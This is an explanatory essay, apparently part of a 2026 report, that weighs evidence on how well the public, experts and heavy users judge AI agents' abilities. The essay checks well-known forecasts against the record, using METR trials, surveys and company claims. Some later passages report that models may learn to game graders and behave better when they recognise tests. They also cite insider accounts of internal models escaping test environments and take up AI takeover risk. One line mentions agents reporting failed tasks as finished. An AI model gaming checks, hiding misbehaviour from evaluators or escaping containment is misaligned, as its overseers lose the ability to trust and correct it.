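A single failure can lower people's opinion of a system more than it should. If a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, anyone can see the mistake, and a person who made it would seem incapable of much else. Dreyfuss and Raux found this reaction outside the laboratory too, in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users lost trust and came back less often after answers that were no less informative than others but looked less like what a person would say. Such failures are also easy to remember and share, while people rarely post about routine successes, such as an agent renaming 400 files correctly.

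Many people's impressions are also out of date. At METR's latest growth rate, someone who gave up on AI a year ago is judging a system with roughly a tenth of the time horizon of the best one today. People who use only a free chatbot may also be judging a weaker system if its maker reserves the strongest models for paying customers, but it is uncertain how much this lowers the public's estimates.

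A large part of the public has little direct experience to update. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 51% of adults did not use chatbots at all, and only 24% used one daily or more often. Two-thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to try one in the next year. Asked why they stayed away, they gave these as major reasons:

| Reason for not using AI chatbots | Major reason |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% |
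| Concerned about how personal information will be used | 54% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% |

People who avoid chatbots because they distrust the answers' accuracy may stay distrustful, since they will not notice if the answers improve. Most non-users had other major reasons, though, and better models would not resolve privacy concerns.

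In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and 49% used chatbots, so at least one adult in ten read the summaries without using a chatbot. A summary of a few sentences gives these people almost no basis for judging whether software could spend an afternoon repairing a program.

Contact with agents is probably even rarer, because a person has to give an agent a job worth doing and access to files or accounts. This may be the biggest reason people underestimate AI, since those who judge it by chatbots alone miss most of what has changed since 2024. Lack of contact can also lead people to overestimate agents, because those who have never seen one lose track of an order or report a failed task as finished have only advertising to judge by.

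It is easier to show that all of these mechanisms exist than to measure how many people they affect. Psychologists often recruit participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the answers that a Prolific sample and a nationally representative sample gave to the AIMS survey in 2024. The answers differed substantially, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex. An experiment with online volunteers can show that long explanations raise confidence, but it is a poor way to estimate how many Americans they mislead.

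### Estimates set beside measured scores

Testing whether the public overestimates or underestimates agents requires asking people how well agents do a task and comparing the answers with the agents' performance. There is little evidence of this kind. Steyvers and colleagues made such a comparison and found that people overestimated models, but the study covered single answers to test questions. Vafa and colleagues also compared people's expectations with models' performance on questions of this sort.

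*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) addresses a related question by comparing what people say about their use of AI with what they do. It covered 12 tasks, from finding information to writing, each in an easy and a difficult version. In all four categories of task, participants used AI more than they had said they would. The difference was statistically significant for 8 of the 12 easy versions, but only 3 of the 12 difficult ones. Almost nobody planned to use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did. More than a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

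The study concludes that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. People can make this mistake even if they correctly judge what AI can do. For example, a chatbot will almost always name the right day of the week, but asking it takes longer than counting the days. The results are also a reason for caution about polls, because people who misjudge how they will use AI may misreport how they already use it.

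None of these studies measures public estimates of how often an agent finishes a long job alone. A pollster could describe the engagement ring brief from the Remote Labor Index and ask how many of 100 such freelance projects the best agent would complete to a professional standard. Respondents would not need to know what an agent is, and the pollster could compare their answers with the measured result.

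## Do experts and heavy users judge better?

METR compared what one group of professional programmers believed about AI with how long their work actually took, and found that they were wrong about whether AI had made them faster. Professional programmers ought to judge AI agents better than most people do, because many use agents every day and software is the work that agents do best.

### A trial with experienced programmers

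*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 programmers were regular contributors to open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and they had worked on those projects for five years on average.

Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job. The 246 jobs took about two hours each. On the AI jobs the programmers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money to predict the result accurately. The last column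 below applies each figure to a job that takes an hour without AI.

| | Effect of AI on working time | A one-hour job takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The raw times differed by even more, 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder jobs in the AI group, and METR corrected for this. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. AI may therefore have slowed these programmers only slightly, but a 20% saving is far outside the interval, so their misjudgment of AI is more certain than the size of the slowdown.

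Their predictions for individual jobs matched the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6, so they could generally tell long jobs from short ones. But they were wrong about what AI would do for them, and finishing the work barely changed their minds.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and AI slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Their optimism about AI may also have slowed them down by leading them to keep using it on jobs where it didn't help.

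It is less clear why the work felt faster. Some programmers said working with AI took less effort, and an hour of reading and approving may seem shorter than an hour of writing, but the trial did not test this. The outside experts' error is easier to understand, because the evidence they had came from easier tasks or looser measures. In one earlier experiment, programmers with AI finished a simple web server 56% faster, and other studies found large increases in the amount of code people produced.

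The trial was small and tested tools that are now old. Becker and colleagues said at the time that AI might well help on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help in the same setting.

### Newer tools and missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for the ten returning programmers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new programmers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect.

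METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

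Leaving out tasks of this kind can hide most of a real gain. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, for a total of 22 hours out of 100. If the programmer withholds those two tasks from the trial, it measures a saving of only 4 hours out of 80, or 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Time per task is a less informative measure when a programmer starts an agent and works on something else while it runs.

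METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. That is likely, but the argument relies partly on programmers' beliefs about which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial had shown how wrong such beliefs can be. Still, programmers are unlikely to be wrong about a difference as large as two hours versus 20, and one who turns down paid work rather than do it without AI presumably gets some benefit from the tool. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a 20% speed-up using deliberately high assumptions, and does not present that figure as a best guess.

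METR's *Progress Report* (2026) puts the finding more strongly, stating that the new data suggest "material acceleration", but it adds that the method has become unreliable. The safest reading is that the slowdown of early 2025 had probably ended for this kind of programmer by the end of the year, though the size of any speedup is unknown.

### What heavy users report

No later trial has replaced these two. METR (2026) noted in May that most other relevant experiments dated from 2024 or earlier. It had also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about their own gains from AI.

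METR's survey separates speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. They may be right, since skill helps and people with more to gain have more reason to use AI. But the largest estimates look too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

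Respondents also estimated, looking back, that their gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times. At about that time, the programmers in the first trial believed they were saving 20% of their time, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were in fact slower. The survey covers different people and asks about value, so its respondents may have been right about themselves, but their memories alone are not enough to establish that.

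METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Knowing about the first trial may have made their estimates more accurate or just more cautious, and their work may also suit AI less. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that their estimates were more accurate. If that is correct, knowing that people misjudge AI improves judgement more than heavy use does.

The sample poorly represents programmers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other participants came from its staff's networks.

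### How forecasters have scored

A forecast with a number and a date is easier to grade than an impression. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades their forecasts on the 38 questions that had an answer by 2025.

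Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Across four AI questions, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Expertise helped on these questions, but they are not independent, because a single surprise about language models could have made the forecasts on all four wrong. Across all subjects, the two groups were equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

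People who follow AI closely did better over one year. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest survey asked 421 of them about 2025. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI graded the median forecasts:

| End of 2025 | Forecast | Result | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
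| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | Too much |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | Too little |
| Cybench, cybersecurity puzzles | 62% | 82% | Too little |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too little |
| Americans calling technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too much |

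These enthusiasts were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone, yet they underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. That counts against the idea that close followers of AI always exaggerate. But revenue doesn't measure autonomy, since people also pay for chatbots.

The boldest well-known forecast instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. According to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a step that takes a year in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Its qualitative predictions were more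 accurate, including one that agents would be impressive in chosen examples but unreliable in practice.

The group graded its own predictions, and the result depends on how it averages them. Counting each one equally gives a mean of 75%. Later in 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. By all of these figures, the scenario predicted too much too soon, but by less than the first grade suggested.

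The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. All three groups' forecasts were almost certainly too low.

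The experts' median is what METR's old trend, from the previous year, would predict, though they may have reached it another way. Starting from 1.5 hours, a doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of December. The faster rate that METR had published in January gives nearly six hours, if 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% ones.

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. That forecast soon looked too low. By March, the best model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and Cotra now guessed over 100 hours.

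The March forecast may turn out to have been further from the truth than the January forecast it replaced. If METR's reported November figure of about a working week is right, the January forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and the March forecast is so far too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The year has a few weeks left, and the measurement and the comparison between old and new tasks are both imprecise.

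In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cut his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He explained that progress had been slower than he had thought it might be. In 2026 he raised the estimate to just under 30%, because new models had repeatedly beaten his expectations. Nobody can yet check how accurate these estimates are, but they show how strongly a few model releases can sway an expert who has thought about the question for years.

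### Takeover in three years, or a growing chasm

In a November 2026 speech at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to satisfy its graders might behave well only while they can check its work.

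In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to improve quickly and call AI transformative. They take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has effects. They want institutional reform and a society better able to withstand harm from AI.

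Both arguments are consistent with the fact that training works best where a program can score the result. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a limit on what the models can do, while Christiano sees it as a reason to distrust models that score well. Both could be right, since a model might be poor at choosing research questions and very good at fooling a grader.

Greenblatt thinks progress could be fast despite the chasm. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that in March models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected about four times. On such work, an agent can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until it passes them. Greenblatt also finds that models have poor judgement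 in many fields, and that their judgement is improving more slowly than their other abilities. He still shortened his timeline, because agents that do checkable work quickly might speed up AI research even with mediocre judgement.

Much of AI research isn't like that, he adds. It needs expensive experiments, or good judgement about which ones to run.

Forecasting records don't help much in deciding between Christiano and Kapoor's group. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected this later.

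METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters which test results would change their expectations about AI speeding up AI research. They agreed that AI beating people at day-long RE-Bench tasks would matter little, because many already expected it by 2027. AI reached that level in 2025. Beating human researchers at month-long open-ended projects would matter far more.

METR took a small step in that direction in November, when it tested whether models could design evaluations. The models failed. If METR's staff were using half of the models' designs a year from now, the chasm would be closing, and Kapoor and colleagues would have to give up an important part of their argument. If the designs were still useless but time horizons on checkable tasks had grown to months, Christiano's timetable would look less likely, though a takeover might not require good research taste.

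Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. One such doubling is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' view, but several more in quick succession would be harder to reconcile with it. Their view would be supported if the speed-up stalled because people still had to choose and interpret the experiments.

Evidence about gaming is the most relevant to Christiano's worry and the hardest to interpret. His case would be stronger if more capable models cheated more and hid it better. Finding that they cheated less would be reassuring only if they did not know they were being tested, and METR reports that AI systems typically do recognise tests and behave better during them. Records of agents doing real work would therefore be better evidence than another low cheating score in a laboratory.

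Slow adoption by ordinary businesses would not be strong evidence for either view. Kapoor and colleagues predict it, but Christiano could still be right, because an AI could gain power inside the company that built it, where agents already do much of the work. Three years without a disaster would not refute him either, since he gave no probability in the quoted remark. If "high risk" means 30%, there would still be a 70% chance of getting through the period safely.

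### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a theory of who doubts a technology in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built and tested guidance systems doubted the accuracy figures because they knew how much guesswork went into them, and so did critics and people who supported rival weapons. Between these groups were the people with the fewest doubts, who were committed to the missiles and used the figures but had no part in producing them. A graph of doubt against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

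For AI agents, the middle group would include investors, executives who buy agents, and programmers who use them without building or testing models. Some of the evidence fits. The programmers in METR's first trial were users who were confident in a gain that did not exist. In METR's survey, heavier users reported larger gains, and staff at an organisation that tests AI reported the smallest.

Other evidence fits MacKenzie's theory badly. The AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey were much more hopeful about AI than the public was, although many of them probably did not build it. Researchers at AI companies occupy two positions on his graph, because they build the models and also use them all day. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement, like the producers in the theory, but valued the agents highly, like the committed users.

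MacKenzie's producers are not always the most sceptical of their own work either, since someone who has spent years on a model has a reason to believe in it. *Seductive Simulations?* (Lahsen, 2005), a study of climate scientists, described modellers who could be less alert to their models' faults than colleagues who worked with observations.

A proper test of MacKenzie's trough would separate doubt about a claim from uncertainty in general. The superforecasters of 2022 resemble MacKenzie's distant critics in that they doubted AI would win a gold medal, but they put the chance at 2.3%, so they were nearly certain, and they were wrong. Nobody seems to have asked builders, committed users and outsiders for ranges on the same measurable question, such as next year's score on the Remote Labor Index, and then checked whose ranges were too narrow. Until someone does, the trough is a good reason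 to ask how close a confident person is to the test results, but a weak basis for predicting who will be wrong.

### People who have seen the unreleased models

Some insiders have evidence that outside forecasters can't get. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

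An employee who has watched a model break out of a test environment knows something that nobody can learn from a public benchmark. Such knowledge is especially useful for judging whether people underestimate AI, because outsiders who judge it by released products are always judging older work. Newer internal models may already do things that the figures for public agents do not cover.

The employees also have a financial stake, which could bias them either way. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, and believing that its models are extraordinarily powerful supports the share price. But delays could cost the staff money, which makes their warnings more credible than a boast. People who joined a company to work on safety may also be quicker to see danger. Axios says "many" but gives no number, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist.

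Insiders are more reliable about what they have observed, such as a model escaping from a particular test, than about how much AI speeds up their own work. METR's programmers got that kind of judgement wrong after weeks of practice. AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's technical staff have reported a median twofold gain in coding, but nobody has published a trial that checks it.

Insiders' forecasts are even further from what they have seen. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research describes Anthropic as the only AI company known to have such an official timeline, and reports that Jack Clark, one of its founders, confirmed something similar in September 2025. The forecast period has now begun. But the forecast doesn't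 specify a test or who would judge the result, so even after the period ends, Anthropic and its critics could disagree about whether it came true.

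## How did well-known claims fare once the evidence came in?

Some famous claims about AI are specific enough to check, at least in part, unlike Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI". Of the five below, four came from AI companies or their executives, and one from a researcher who thought the industry was promising too much. The possible verdicts are right, right but early, wrong, and too vague to test. "Right but early" means the prediction came true, but later than the speaker said it would.

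### Agents joining the workforce in 2025

Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that "we may see the first AI agents" joining the workforce in 2025, and that they could "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025) dates the post to 6 January 2025. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, soon said agents would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

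Little public evidence supported the prediction at the time. OpenAI released Operator later that month, and Anthropic released Claude Code in February. Devin was already on sale, but it failed most of the jobs that Answer.AI gave it. Altman had presumably seen unreleased products, so he may have had better reasons than he could show.

A year later, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that "none of that ended up happening". He accepts that coding agents had become very good, but argues that nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Altman's claim, though, was about companies rather than the products Newport was judging.

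Gallup regularly asks American employees how often they use AI in their jobs. The 2025 figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, the February figures from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026), and the latest from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
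| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

AI use rose steadily, but five in six employees still did not use it daily in August 2026. Gallup counts any AI tool, so the top row includes someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email twice a year.

Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports estimates from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Generative AI accounted for an estimated 6.3% of working hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2% of them. In a 40-hour week, that saving is 53 minutes per worker, or just under two hours per AI user. If people spent all the saved time on equally productive work, output would rise by about 2%. That would be a large gain for a national economy, but many investors would not consider it material for a single company's output.

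In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 62% of respondents worked for organisations that were at least experimenting with agents, and 39% said AI had affected operating profit (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey in May and June with 1,719 participants for *The state of AI in 2026*. The share of companies using agents at scale in at least one part of the business had risen from 27% to 40% among those with revenues above $1 billion, but stayed flat at 22% among smaller ones. The share of respondents who said AI had contributed to profit was little changed, at 37%. Only about 6% both credited AI with at least 5% of their profit and called its effect significant.

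In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39%.

Profit is an imperfect test of Altman's claim, because a company can produce more but pass the gain on to customers through lower prices. It can also spend the gain on AI, and one respondent in five said that running costs were limiting their organisation's use of it. The answers are also opinions, and about 44% of those who described their own use of AI were top executives. Some answers do seem to reflect a change in output, as nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a software product because it could build one with coding agents.

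Employees describe smaller changes. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. In May, only 14% of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

Altman's claim could hardly fail as worded, because he wrote "may" and a single useful agent at a single firm would count as the "first". Most readers took him to mean that agents would noticeably change what companies in general produced in 2025, and that prediction was wrong. The mid-2026 surveys do not show such a change either, although software is a likely exception.

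### AI writing 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether the design was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

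Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but the forecast was bold even for his own company. The share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude was "in the low single digits" until Claude Code came out that February, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The six months ended on 10 September. Soon afterwards The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. This is weak evidence, even though the prediction came from the chief executive of Claude's own maker, because it is a chatbot's summary of industry surveys.

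In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, estimated an average of about 50% of merged code, with 90% on a minority of teams. Counting all single-use scripts might have brought the figure close to 90%, but few people would understand the claim that way.

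By January 2026 individual engineers had gone further. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI had written all of his code for more than two months. Cherny was one of the keenest users in the world and was describing his own work, so his account is weak evidence of the average programmer's experience.

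The next table adds Google's figures for itself (Google, 2026) and two surveys in which programmers estimated how much of their own code AI generated. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The toolmaker JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers, according to its *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). The JetBrains result comes from Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026).

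| Whose code | When | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code, Redwood Research's estimate |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged code |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that engineers approved |
| Sonar's respondents | 2025 | 42% | Code AI wrote or "significantly assisted" |
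| JetBrains' respondents | May to July 2026 | 47% | New code |

Anthropic's share rose from almost nothing to more than 80% in about 15 months, which is remarkable even though it missed the deadline. The share among programmers in general was still a little under half in the JetBrains survey, eight to ten months after the deadline. The two surveys also average individual estimates, so someone who writes ten lines of code a day counts as much as someone who writes a thousand.

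#### Why nobody has an industry-wide figure

Counting AI-written code directly is harder than asking people about it. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched a collection of more than 180 million software projects for traces of agents. Some agents save changes under their own account, some add a line to the description of each change, and others leave only a settings file. A search for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 saved changes. A search that also covered the descriptions found 850,157, about 30 times as many.

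*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025. That was five weeks after the deadline for the prediction that AI would write 90% of code. Even 19% is a minimum, since a programmer can save an agent's work under a human name and leave no trace. A trace can also overstate an agent's part in a particular change, because a line crediting Claude as co-author does not show how much Claude wrote. The estimate covers the share of projects rather than the share of code, but it is hard to reconcile with AI writing nearly all code.

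#### How much a share of code is worth

In an early-2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said the 90% had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. The company's later figure of "more than 80%" fits poorly with that, unless he was counting different code or Anthropic was being cautious. But he also called the share of lines "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. The March 2025 transcript supports him on that point.

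The share of code written by AI is a weak criterion because a high share can mean either that AI has taken over the old work or that it has added a great deal of new code on top. By Anthropic's own count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when almost all code was human-written. If Claude wrote 80% of the 2026 code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024. If Claude wrote 95%, the human-written part would have fallen to 0.4 times the 2024 amount.

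The new code may also be worth less. METR (2026) tried to estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers, and one version of its calculation gave a factor of 2.33 to 2.66. METR noted that the true gain could be smaller because AI may use twice as many lines for the same function, some of the code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, and researchers may produce some of it for fun. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and has said that the overall gain in its research and development was "well short of" twofold.

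Evidence from other companies is similar. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers got more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per change all grew several times faster than their output. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in an annual survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved greatly over that year, so the drop may reflect more realistic estimates or a different group of respondents.

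Amodei's forecast was wrong for the industry. If "more than 80%" is close enough to 90%, it came true for Anthropic no more than about eight months late. The idea that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026 came true for some engineers but not for the company as a whole.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Weil made a much more specific claim in October 2025, when he was leading OpenAI's work on science. He posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems, many easy to state and very hard to solve. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved.

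GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and the model had searched the literature more thoroughly than he had. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

OpenAI had the evidence to avoid the mistake, because days earlier one of its researchers, Sébastien Bubeck, had correctly described a similar result as a success at literature search. Finding a forgotten proof in an old paper that uses different vocabulary is useful to mathematicians, but it does not show that a model can produce a new proof. The word "found" can describe either, but "previously unsolved" implied a new proof.

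In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model showed that language models can do original mathematics by disproving a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a one-unit side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points, and the model proved that it can grow faster than he thought. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

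On 6 October 2026, almost exactly a year after Weil's post, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them (0.4%) the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, noted in November that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof step by step.

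The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The low percentage doesn't diminish the proofs, but a reader who saw only the successes could easily overestimate the model's chance of making progress on the next open problem.

Weil's claim was wrong. He said GPT-5 had already solved particular problems, but other people had solved them. The 2026 results came from other models, so they do not make his claim correct. They do show that a retracted claim is a poor guide to what the next model can do.

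### A leap in hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than earlier ones that the company would restrict access. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Most of the evidence at the time came from Anthropic's own tests, which outsiders without access could not repeat.

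Anthropic later wrote that in its first weeks, Mythos Preview had found "more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity software vulnerabilities". It added that the difficulty in defending software had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and many flaws never lead to a working attack. Suppose a program reserves space for a 100-character file name but never checks the name's length. Someone who notices the missing check in the code has found a flaw. To exploit it, an attacker has to write an overlong name whose extra characters land in the right part of the computer's memory, get past the protections there and make the machine run the attacker's commands.

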